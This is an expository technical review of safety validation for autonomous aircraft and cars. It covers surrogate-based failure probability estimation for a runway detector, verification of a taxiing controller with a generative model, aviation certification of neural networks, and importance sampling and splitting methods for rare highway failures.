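Part-X estimates how much of the disturbance space causes failure, but not how often the system will fail in use. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines a similar surrogate with a disturbance model to estimate the failure probability directly. Its main example is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. The American company Xwing was developing it so that a cargo aircraft could land itself.

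The network takes colour images from a forward-facing camera and marks the corners of the runway, which the aircraft can use to estimate its position. An image counts as a failure if the network misses the runway. Moss and colleagues described each test by the angle of the approach, from 1 to 7 degrees, and the distance to the runway, from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and used the flight simulator X-Plane to generate the image. They searched over these two numbers rather than individual pixels because almost every arrangement of pixels is noise. Their disturbance model centres the angle on 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and makes short distances more likely than long ones.

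### Choosing tests from passes and failures

Each test gives only a pass or a failure, with no robustness value. The surrogate is a Gaussian process whose output goes through an S-shaped curve, so that it lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a predicted chance of failure. Let f be that prediction for some approach, σ its uncertainty, and p the density of the disturbance model there. In round t, three rules each choose one new test:

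1. To reduce uncertainty, the first rule picks the approach with the largest σ × p^(1/αt), where α is a constant.
2. To refine the failure boundary, the second picks the approach with the largest (f(1 − f) + 0.1σ) × p^(1/αt). The term f(1 − f) is greatest at f = 0.5, where the prediction changes from pass to failure.
3. The third draws an approach at random from the regions where the surrogate predicts failure, favouring approaches that are likely in use.

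The exponent 1/αt gradually removes the preference for likely approaches. With α = 1, an approach 100 times less likely than another has 1% of the other's weight in the first round and 63% by the tenth.

After the last round, the surrogate predicts a pass or a failure at each point of a 500 × 500 grid. The estimated failure probability is the sum of p over the points where the surrogate predicts failure, divided by the sum of p over all points. This is a simple form of importance sampling with the grid as the proposal distribution, and it needs no further simulation.

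Moss and colleagues measured what each rule contributes on a problem with two separate failure regions, using 90 tests at a time. All three rules together gave an average error of 3.6%. Boundary refinement alone was off by 94%, because without exploration its tests can concentrate on a single region. Exploration alone was off by only 4.4%, but just 4% of its tests were failures, compared with 30% for the three rules together, so engineers had far fewer failures to study.

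### Problems with a known answer

Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure probability. The table gives the error in the estimated failure probability after 999 tests. The last three columns are for the same surrogate trained on tests chosen in simpler ways. A Sobol sequence is a standard way to spread points evenly.

| Problem | Three rules | Uniform random tests | Sobol sequence | Regular grid |
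|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, shaped like the detector's failures | 0.7% | 26% | 51% | 58% |
| Two square regions | 0.7% | 17% | 27% | 26% |
| Three smooth regions | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Plain Monte Carlo testing had larger errors even with 252,500 runs, and it found no failures on the first problem. The failure probability for that problem is about 4 in 100 million according to the published formulas, so 252,500 runs would produce 0.01 failures on average.

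Here, 999 tests can be enough to estimate a probability below the limit set by the rule of three, because failures fill about a third of the input space. They are rare only because the disturbance model gives that third almost no probability. A few tests spread across the space will find the failure region, and the surrogate then only has to locate its boundary. All 999 tests could miss a failure region that was both unlikely and tiny, and the estimate would then leave it out.

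### Results for the runway detector

The detector failed 571 of its 999 tests. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and had stabilized after just over 400 tests. Random testing would have produced about six failures in 999 runs, so the method gave engineers almost a hundred times as many to examine.

The gain is smaller for someone who has to decide whether the detector is safe. Six failures in 999 independent runs would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.3% for the failure rate, whatever the shape of the failure region. The estimate of 0.58% has no such interval. The method's exploration rule ensures only that the tests will eventually cover the whole space. Importance sampling, which Moss and colleagues describe as unbiased, cannot correct the surrogate's mistakes here because it reweights the surrogate's predictions.

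A tester could get a finite-sample guarantee with extra runs. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 new approaches from the disturbance model, and the surrogate predicts every result correctly. The rule of three then gives 95% confidence that the surrogate is wrong on at most 0.3% of approaches. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.58% + 0.30% = 0.88%.

That bound would still depend on the disturbance model, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that a model learned from flight data would be more realistic. Small changes to the disturbance model can greatly change the failure probability. If the detector failed on exactly those approaches steeper than 4.26 degrees, its failure probability would be 0.58% under their model, but 1.8% if the standard deviation of the approach angle were 0.6 degrees instead of 0.5.

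Two parameters also leave out most of what changes a pilot's view of a runway, including the weather, the time of day, the aircraft's roll and the airport. Moss and colleagues propose adding such parameters, but a grid with 500 points for each of six parameters would have more than 10^16 points, so they would need a different proposal distribution.

Finally, the estimate is for a single image. An aircraft takes many images during an approach, so one miss may do no harm. But consecutive images are nearly alike, so a detector that misses the runway in one will probably miss it in the next. Estimating how often landings would go wrong requires simulating whole approaches.

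### From certification plan to military trials

Moss and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method was supplementing the FAA's certification process for the cargo aircraft, alongside the usual procedures for airborne software. FlightGlobal reported that Xwing had sent the FAA a certification plan in April 2023, aiming to fly commercial cargo without a pilot on board. Joby, an aircraft developer, acquired Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024, according to Goldstein's *Joby Completes Autonomous Caravan Exercise With U.S. Air Force*.

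By then the system had made more than 500 automatic landings. Even if all of them used the detector and none went wrong, 500 landings would only support the claim that the failure probability is below 0.6% per landing.

In the summer of 2025, the aircraft flew daily between Hawaiian islands while its operators were in Guam. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* adds that a safety pilot was on every flight but did not have to touch the controls. These flights were military trials, which are very different from carrying commercial cargo with nobody on board.

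### Replacing the camera with a generator

A proof could cover the cases between the tests, but it needs a definition of every image the camera might produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a generative model in place of that definition. (Sydney Katz, the lead author, is not the Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) The system it studies steers a Cessna Caravan, the type Xwing modified, as it taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. A neural network takes a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels and estimates the distance from the centreline, p, in metres and the heading error, θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

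Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 X-Plane images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. In this kind of network, a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes four numbers as input. Two are the aircraft's true position and heading, and the other two account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Verification tools could not handle the generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate it.

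Joined end to end, the generator and the controller form a single network that turns four numbers into a steering angle. The proof then works as follows:

1. It divides the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verification tool finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can give, for every position and heading in the cell and every allowed value of the other two numbers.
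3. From these limits, it works out every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeats the calculation from there.

For example, a cell might cover positions 3.00 to 3.17 metres from the centreline and headings 2.0 to 2.5 degrees away from it. If the tool finds that the steering angle in this cell must lie between −4 and −2 degrees, then after one second the aircraft is 3.17 to 3.39 metres from the centreline, with a heading between −2.0 and 0.5 degrees. The aircraft could be in any cell that overlaps these ranges, so the next step of the proof starts from all of them. The proof therefore covers every position the aircraft would reach, and may also cover some it never would.

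Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position there, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for starts near the edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. They also showed, as no finite number of test runs could, that from every start on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

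### What the generator leaves out

The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. To measure how well these cover the training images, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. They did not expect exact matches, so the proof covers images that resemble the training images, not the training images themselves. To cover the training images too, the proof would have to hold for every image within a certain distance of a generated one, and they left combining generated images with pixel noise to future work. They measured coverage on the images the generator learned from, so the results give little idea of how well the generator covers another stretch of runway, let alone rain or long shadows.

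A worse image generator can make a proof easier. Katz and colleagues rejected one version that drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on it would have been valid, but it would not have covered any image with a dash. In the version they kept, they excluded the outer values of the two extra inputs, where the generator often drew flawed images. This removed 36% of the possible combinations but, by their measure, reduced coverage only slightly.

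Researchers using adaptive stress testing had already found sequences of image noise that made a network steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway. Those failures don't contradict the proof, because the generator was not built to produce such noise.

Rare gaps in coverage add up from step to step, as errors in a world model do. If one image in 1,000 falls outside what the proof covers and the controller uses one image per second, the proof guarantees success over the 16 seconds it takes to reach the centre with a probability of only about 98.4%.

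Moss and colleagues ran their detector on the simulator's own images, so every failure they found does occur in the simulator. The taxiing proof has no gaps between tests and follows the aircraft over time, but it applies to an imitation of the simulator, which is one step further from a real runway. If X-Plane draws wet tarmac wrongly, both results could be wrong and the calculations would not show it. Moss and colleagues suggest checking the simulator by flying some of the approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the results with the simulated ones. The same check would help the taxiing proof.

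### Better images and harder proofs

The taxiing proof was feasible partly because the controller's images were so small. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the original colour images were 200 × 360 pixels. Each contained 216,000 numbers, compared with 128 in the version the controller used. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) identifies a deeper conflict, because verification needs a tightly limited set of images but developers design generators to produce varied ones.

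*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents an image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. A proof that uses this model covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. On taxiing images not used in training, the new model's typical pixel error was about a fifth lower than that of the generator used in the original proof.

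Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verification itself, using the example of a car that must brake for an obstacle. Cai and colleagues had divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. The network did not cause most of these failures, because the published braking figures imply that in about 32% of the starting states the car is too close and too fast for even full braking to stop it in time.

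Akinwande and colleagues found that the more accurate network was harder to verify. On colour images, a large network judged distance with an average error of 0.17 metres, and a small one with an error of 0.38 metres. In about ten hours on one graphics processor, the verification procedure proved 120 cells safe for the small network and 10 for the large one. They also state that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera it replaces.

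### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have not settled what evidence to require for a machine-learned component. Existing rules assign airborne software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For conventional software, developers measure how much of the code their tests run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is useless for a neural network, because a single test can run all of its code.

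The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how badly a network can perform on data it has not seen. A certificate from held-out samples is a simple example of such a bound. The published estimate for the runway detector doesn't include one, and the taxiing proof doesn't provide one for real images. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially not accept learned components at levels A or B. A detector that guided landings without a pilot would probably be at one of those levels, unless other equipment could catch its mistakes.

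The FAA handles certification case by case. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for a network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data. Applicants must then show that the deployed system meets these requirements.

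A joint American and European standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is still in draft. Its first edition is limited to level C and below, and to networks that do not keep learning in service. The two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of the year as the target. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned because the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and not on how the finished network performs. Both validations above examine the finished network, so they fit the FAA's approach better than they fit a standard based on the development process.

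EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". The runway detector's tests included very steep and very shallow approaches, but we could not tell from the two parameters how it performs in fog or at night.

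## Highway driving in rare-event simulation

The runway detector's tests had only two parameters, so Moss and colleagues could add up the failure probability over a grid. A highway test has to specify every nearby car's starting position and speed and how its driver behaves, which can take hundreds of numbers, too many for a grid. Between 2018 and 2020, Matthew O'Kelly, Aman Sinha and their co-authors published three methods for estimating small failure probabilities in problems of this kind.

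Monte Carlo testing is simpler but requires too many runs. For a small failure probability p, the standard error after N runs is about √(p/N), so a relative error of 10% takes N = 100/p runs. For an event with a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs, or about 32 years of simulated driving if each run lasts ten seconds.

### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws disturbances from a proposal distribution that makes failures common. Let d(x) be the density of a disturbance sequence x under the disturbance model, and q(x) its density under the proposal. Each failed run counts with the weight w(x) = d(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is

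p̂ = (1/N) × (sum of w(x) over the runs that failed).

If the proposal produces some failure 1,000 times too often, each occurrence counts for a thousandth, so the average comes out right. This holds for any proposal that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. How much the estimate varies depends heavily on the proposal, because its variance is

(1/N) × [∫ d(x)²/q(x) dx − p²],

where the integral covers all failures. With q(x) in the denominator, the variance becomes huge if the proposal rarely produces a failure that is fairly likely in real use.

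The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their real likelihood, so q(x) = d(x)/p for failures and zero for everything else. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires knowing p and every failure in advance. But even a rough approximation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If half of a proposal's runs are failures, in the right proportions, the relative error after N runs is 1/√N, so 100 runs give the 10% accuracy that would otherwise take 100 million.

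### The cross-entropy method on Interstate 80

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, looked for a good proposal with the cross-entropy method. It begins with an easier problem and gradually makes it harder:

1. Draw a few thousand runs from the current proposal.
2. Treat the most dangerous 1% as failures for now, even if all of them passed.
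3. Weight these runs by d(x)/q(x) and shift the proposal towards them.
4. Repeat, so that the most dangerous 1% come closer and closer to real failures.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, draw fresh runs from the best proposal so far and calculate the weighted estimate.

Step 3 searches a chosen family of distributions for the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal. Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

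O'Kelly and colleagues recreated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, in a video game engine. The car under test drove among five others, which were controlled by a neural network that had learned to imitate drivers in recorded traffic. Each test had about 500 parameters, 404 of them weights in that network. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during the run, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speed and direction.

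The method learned to simulate traffic that boxed the car in, with the cars behind it driving about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as Monte Carlo testing, depending on the threshold and the driving system. For the driving system that relied on lidar (a laser range sensor), learning the proposal took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. The comparison with Monte Carlo testing used equal numbers of runs but did not count these 500,000.

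These experiments, not a convergence theorem, support the learned proposal. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted the search to distributions with a single peak and limited how far the distributions could move, to keep the weights numerically stable and the simulated drivers realistic. A proposal with one peak may fit one kind of crash well and rarely produce another.

### Multilevel splitting and OpenPilot

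Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, avoided choosing a family of distributions. They used adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones:

1. Draw N runs from the disturbance model and rank them by time to collision.
2. Discard a fixed share of the runs, starting with the safest. The cut-off becomes the new level.
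3. Replace the discarded runs with copies of the remaining ones.
4. Make several small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that takes it back above the level, and accept the others at rates that keep the copies in line with the disturbance model.
5. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If every round discards half the runs, 20 rounds lead to an event with a probability of (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

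Norden and colleagues cite a theorem by Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, which shows that the estimate is unbiased and that its relative variance grows with ln(1/p) instead of 1/p. For a one-in-a-million event, that is a factor of about 14 instead of a million. But the theorem applies to an idealised case where each copy becomes an independent draw. In practice, a few small random changes leave a copy close to where it started. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of runs and the quality of these changes limit which kinds of failure the method can find.

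The study tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI that had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, it drove on a one-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars in varying weather. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which happened in about 1 run in 10,000. A car at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in a ten-second run, so this rate is about one failure every 1,250 miles.

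The reference value came from 160,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, which at this rate would contain only about 16 failures. With so few, the true figure could be anywhere from one in 800 miles to one in 2,200. Splitting reduced the variance by up to ten times compared with the same number of plain runs, but plain runs did better for events more common than 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalising flow on the failures. This neural network turns random noise into realistic samples and can calculate how likely each one is, so it can serve as a proposal distribution. It reduced the variance about a hundredfold.

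In some of the failures, low sun blinded the camera. OpenPilot's perception software correctly marked the position of the car ahead as very uncertain, but the planning software did not allow enough for the uncertainty and accelerated into that car. Neither part had failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem. That is a difficulty for the component-by-component approach that Corso favoured.

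The failure rate is harder to believe as an estimate for real roads. At one failure per 1,250 miles, OpenPilot would have failed 8,000 times in its 10 million miles, yet Norden and colleagues noted a lack of publicly discussed incidents. Human drivers may have prevented most of these failures. The simulated car also lacked the radar that most vehicles with OpenPilot use, and it had five other cars nearby in every run.

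### Neural bridge sampling

In 2020, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard cut-offs of splitting with a gradual penalty. Let f(x) be the safety score of a run and γ the score at which it counts as a failure. The method multiplies the probability of each safe run by e^(−β(f(x) − γ)) and leaves failures alone. At β = 0 this is the disturbance model, and as β grows only failures keep any weight. Each round works as follows:

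1. Raise β until the total remaining probability falls to a chosen share of its previous value.
2. Resample the runs, favouring those that are still likely under the new β.
3. Move each run several steps, guided by the gradient of the safety score, which shows how to change the disturbances to make the run more dangerous.
4. Train a normalising flow that maps the runs onto a standard bell curve, so that the old and new distributions overlap more.
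5. Use both the old and the new runs to estimate how much probability the round removed.

Step 5 estimates each ratio using a "bridge" distribution halfway between the old and new distributions, which gives the method its name. The estimated failure probability is the product of these ratios, with a final correction for runs that are still safe.

Sinha and colleagues prove that for large N, the relative mean-square error is at most 2KD/N. Here N is the number of runs the method uses at a time, K is the number of rounds, and D, which is at least 1, measures how poorly successive distributions overlap. Suppose that the method reaches a probability of one in a million in six rounds, with D = 5 and N = 1,000. The formula then gives 0.06, a typical error of about 24%. With ten moves per round, the method takes 73,000 simulator evaluations, while Monte Carlo testing needs about 17 million runs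 for the same accuracy. However, the theorem gives no bound for 1,000 actual runs, because it is asymptotic and assumes that the moves in step 3 mix completely.

Sinha and colleagues tried the method on simpler control problems instead of highway driving. The table shows typical relative errors, calculated from their mean-square errors over ten trials. All methods had the same simulation budget.

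| Test | Failures per million runs | Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered car climbing out of a valley | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing in gusts, first design | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing in gusts, second design | 240 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

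Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo testing on the car in the valley, where the failures fill a thin, twisted region that is hard to explore with small random changes. Other researchers had formally verified this car's controller for starts at zero speed. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, the controller failed 16 times in a million.

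The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one had more than twice the other's rate of very bad runs. The table's errors for the racing game include only the spread between trials. The reference values, from 2 million runs each, were too uncertain to show whether the estimates were too low on average.

### Precise estimates that are far too low

Suppose a sideways gust is the only disturbance and follows a normal distribution. The system fails if the gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations to the right, which has a probability of 1 in a million, or 4.29 to the left, which has a probability of 9 in a million. A proposal distribution centred on 4.75 to the right produces failures in half its runs. After 10,000 runs, the estimated failure probability is 1 in a million, with a 95% margin of about 5%, although the true value is 10 in a million.

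This estimate is still mathematically unbiased. The proposal could produce a strong gust to the left, but the chance is less than 1 in 10^19 per run. Such a run would have a weight of around 10^14 and give an impossible estimated probability of about ten billion. Over every possible repetition of the test, these estimates would exactly offset the low ones on average, but nobody will ever see one. The reported margin does not reflect this problem, because it is calculated from the spread of the weights among the observed failures, which are all of one kind.

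*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens for a class of two-sided failures like these. As the failures get rarer, the true relative variance grows exponentially, but the estimate settles on the probability of the side that the proposal covers, and the error calculated from the runs stays small.

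They also observed it in experiments. On a problem with two inputs and two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method gave estimates about 50% too low while usually reporting a relative error under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to either side. The cross-entropy method learned only one of these two failures. Over ten trials, its estimates were on average 54% too low with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so repeating the test would have made engineers more confident in a wrong answer.

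The Interstate 80 results may contain a milder case. The table gives O'Kelly and colleagues' estimates of dangerous events per million runs, with standard errors.

| Driving system and time-to-collision threshold | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 seconds | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 |
| Lidar, 0.15 seconds | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 |
| Lidar, 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| Lidar, 0.20 seconds | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 |
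| Camera, 0.22 seconds | 113 ± 46 | 59 ± 18 |
| Camera, 0.23 seconds | 206 ± 62 | 130 ± 29 |
| Camera, 0.24 seconds | 432 ± 90 | 190 ± 31 |
| Camera, 0.25 seconds | 675 ± 113 | 452 ± 135 |

The cross-entropy estimate is lower in seven of the eight rows, and in two of them the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The rows for each system share the same runs, so they are not independent evidence. Chance could explain the pattern, but a proposal that misses some kinds of crash would also produce it. O'Kelly and colleagues regard the camera estimates as better calibrated than the Monte Carlo ones because they vary less, but low variation is misleading in the gust example.

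### A certificate against missed failures

Arief and colleagues proposed a method whose estimate may be too high but is very unlikely to be much too low. It depends on an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity: if some combination of disturbances causes a failure, then making any of them more extreme also causes one. It follows that if a car copes with hard braking ahead on a wet road, it also copes with gentler braking on a drier one. Each passed run therefore proves that a whole box of milder disturbances is safe. The method has two stages:

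1. Collect runs by any search method and mark all the boxes that the passed runs prove safe. Train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then tighten its threshold until everything it calls safe lies inside those boxes. Whatever remains is an outer approximation, a region that contains every failure and some safe runs as well.
2. Find all the dominating points of this region, which are the most likely disturbances in each part of it. Build a proposal with a peak at every one of them, and use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region.

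In the gust example, suppose the strongest gusts the system passed were 4.6 standard deviations to the right and 4.2 to the left. The method counts every gust beyond those values as a possible failure, so it estimates a failure probability of about 15 in a million, which is above the true 10 in a million. If the tester had never tried a gust to the left, the method would count that whole side as possible failure and the estimate would be at least 50%, making the gap in the testing obvious.

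The method has what Arief and colleagues call a relaxed efficiency certificate. There is at most a chosen small chance that the estimate falls more than a chosen fraction below the true failure probability p, and the number of runs needed grows only as a power of ln(1/p) as failures get rarer. The certificate does not give a bound after a particular number of runs, such as 10,000.

The certificate holds only if the failures are monotone, the disturbance model is known exactly and has light tails, and the search in stage 2 finds every dominating point. An optimisation program can do that search exactly because the network, like the ACAS Xu networks, uses ReLU units.

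In Arief and colleagues' driving example, a car follows another whose driver changes the throttle at random every four seconds for a minute. Monte Carlo testing with 10,000 runs found no crash. They report that 1,000 runs would be enough to check a crash rate of 1 in 100 million to within about 1%, in 400 seconds instead of 3.7 months. Stage 2 needs no simulator because the network's output determines which disturbances count as failures. The 1% is therefore the error in estimating the probability of the outer approximation, and that probability can be well above the crash rate.

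The assumption suits following one car in a single lane, because harder braking by the car ahead is nearly always more dangerous. But Arief and colleagues checked it only by plotting a few pairs of the 15 disturbances. The assumption probably fails on a busy highway, where a car that cuts in is most dangerous at one particular moment and can be harmless if it moves earlier or later. For such cases, they suggest training a network to transform the disturbances into a form where the assumption holds, but the method then has no guarantee.

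Some researchers think that requiring a proposal to cover every dominating point is too strict. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) proposes a looser criterion for problems with too many of these points to find them all, but warns that it brings back the risk of underestimation. Missing an unlikely region does little harm. For example, a proposal that covered only gusts to the left would give an estimate just 10% too low. But someone testing a black box can't tell how likely the missed region is.

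### Proposals that react to the system

Delecki and colleagues dealt with the problem by using a small neural network as the proposal. The network takes the system's current state as input and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance only, whereas most earlier methods choose a whole sequence of disturbances without regard to what happens during the run. The weight of a run is the product of d/q over its steps.

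This makes it easier to cover several kinds of failure. The network learned to push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning. Small random movements at the start determined that direction, so one rule produced falls in both directions.

A proposal that depends on the system's state can also avoid shifting the disturbances at steps that don't affect whether the run fails. Suppose only ten of a run's 200 steps affect the outcome. Shifting the disturbances at the other 190 by a quarter of a standard deviation each multiplies the mean squared weight by e^(190/16), or more than 100,000, and the number of runs needed rises at least as much.

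To train the network, Delecki and colleagues keep a set of runs that gradually comes to resemble the real distribution of failures. In each round, the network generates new runs. A new run with weight w′ always replaces an old run with weight w if w′ is larger, and otherwise replaces it with probability w′/w. They soften the failure criterion so that near misses also get some weight. They then train the network on the updated set. The next table shows the average relative error and its standard deviation over ten trials of 50,000 runs.

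| System | Failures per million runs | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39% ± 99% | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian crossing | 59 | 15% ± 36% | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 22 | 30% ± 55% | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 66 | 39% ± 88% | 63% ± 175% | 6% ± 10% |

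The state-dependent proposal is clearly the most accurate, with average errors of 2% to 6%. The reference values, which came from 10 million plain runs, are themselves slightly uncertain. For the pendulum, those runs would contain about 200 failures, giving an estimate with a standard error of 7%. The method does not guarantee that the network finds every kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues could confirm that it did here because the failures were common enough to check.

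### Finite-sample bounds for weighted runs

The rule of three and its extensions work for runs that count as 0 or 1, and weighted runs can take other values. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound for them. (A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controller can meet its requirement.) They take a share α of their runs from a distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from the disturbance model. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which rules out the enormous weights of the gust example. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

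p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The bound holds however badly the tester has aimed.

Dietrich and colleagues applied the weighted bound to a simulated quadcopter that must stay within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β of one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the standard bound on plain runs. The weighted bound removed most of the excess over the true probability, but plain testing can already measure a failure rate this high well.

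For rare failures, this bound is weaker than the rule of three. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 8.6W/N, compared with 3/N for the rule of three. In the gust example, aiming half of 10,000 runs at gusts to the right gives a bound of 0.17%, which is valid but 170 times the true value. If 10,000 plain runs had produced no failure, the rule of three would have given a bound of 0.03%.

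A better formula could improve on 8.6, but no proposal reduces the number of runs needed to rule out unknown kinds of failure unless the tester assumes something about where failures lie, as Arief and colleagues do. A proposal that draws some disturbances more often than the disturbance model must draw others less often, so there could always be an unknown failure region of probability p that the proposal reaches with probability p or less on each run. The chance that N runs all miss that region is at least (1 − p)^N, the same expression that leads to the rule of three. Importance sampling can still measure known kinds of failure with far fewer runs.

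### Errors in the disturbance model and the simulator

Like the runway detector's estimate, all of these estimates inherit any errors in the disturbance model, and such errors matter more for rarer failures. If real gusts have a standard deviation 10% larger than the model's, an event with a modeled probability of 1 in 100 has a true probability of 1.7 in 100, and one modeled at 1 in a million has a true probability of 7.8 in a million. Reducing the statistical error to 5% is of little use when an error in the model could make the estimate wrong by a factor of eight.

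Traffic is much harder to model than gusts. O'Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same highway recordings and fitted a normal distribution to the networks' weights to produce a range of simulated drivers. The most dangerous simulated drivers come from the extremes of that distribution. Those extremes reflect how much the trained networks differed from one another, which may have little to do with how often real people drive dangerously. The recordings also could not show how people behave around automated cars.

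Both highway papers acknowledge that their estimates are most useful when the disturbance model is accurate. Norden and colleagues add that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic graphics or human behaviour. They argue, however, that the search still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even if the scenarios' estimated probabilities are wrong, and they see road testing as the way to confirm simulated results.

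Importance sampling helps somewhat when the disturbance model is uncertain. Since each weight is d(x)/q(x), an engineer can substitute another plausible d(x) and recalculate the estimate without new runs, as long as the proposal covered the disturbances that matter under the new model. If the estimate changes from one in a million to one in 100,000, it is uncertain by at least a factor of ten. Reweighting cannot correct errors in the simulator itself, such as OpenPilot's missing radar.

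### Adding a few real tests

Some researchers combine many simulated tests with a few real ones. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes two established approaches and proposes a third. One established approach uses the simulator to decide which real tests to run, then weights their results by importance sampling. The other estimates the simulator's bias and corrects for it.

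A simple form of bias correction repeats some of the simulated tests with a real car. Suppose a car fails 2% of 100,000 simulated tests and engineers recreate 200 of them on a test track. In three, the real car fails although the simulated one passed, and in one, the real car passes although the simulated one failed. The real car therefore fails two more of the 200 tests than the simulated car did, a difference of 1%, so the corrected estimate is 2% + 1% = 3%, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Using the 200 real tests alone would give a standard error of about 1.2 points at the same failure rate. The correction saves many real tests only when the simulated and real results nearly always agree.

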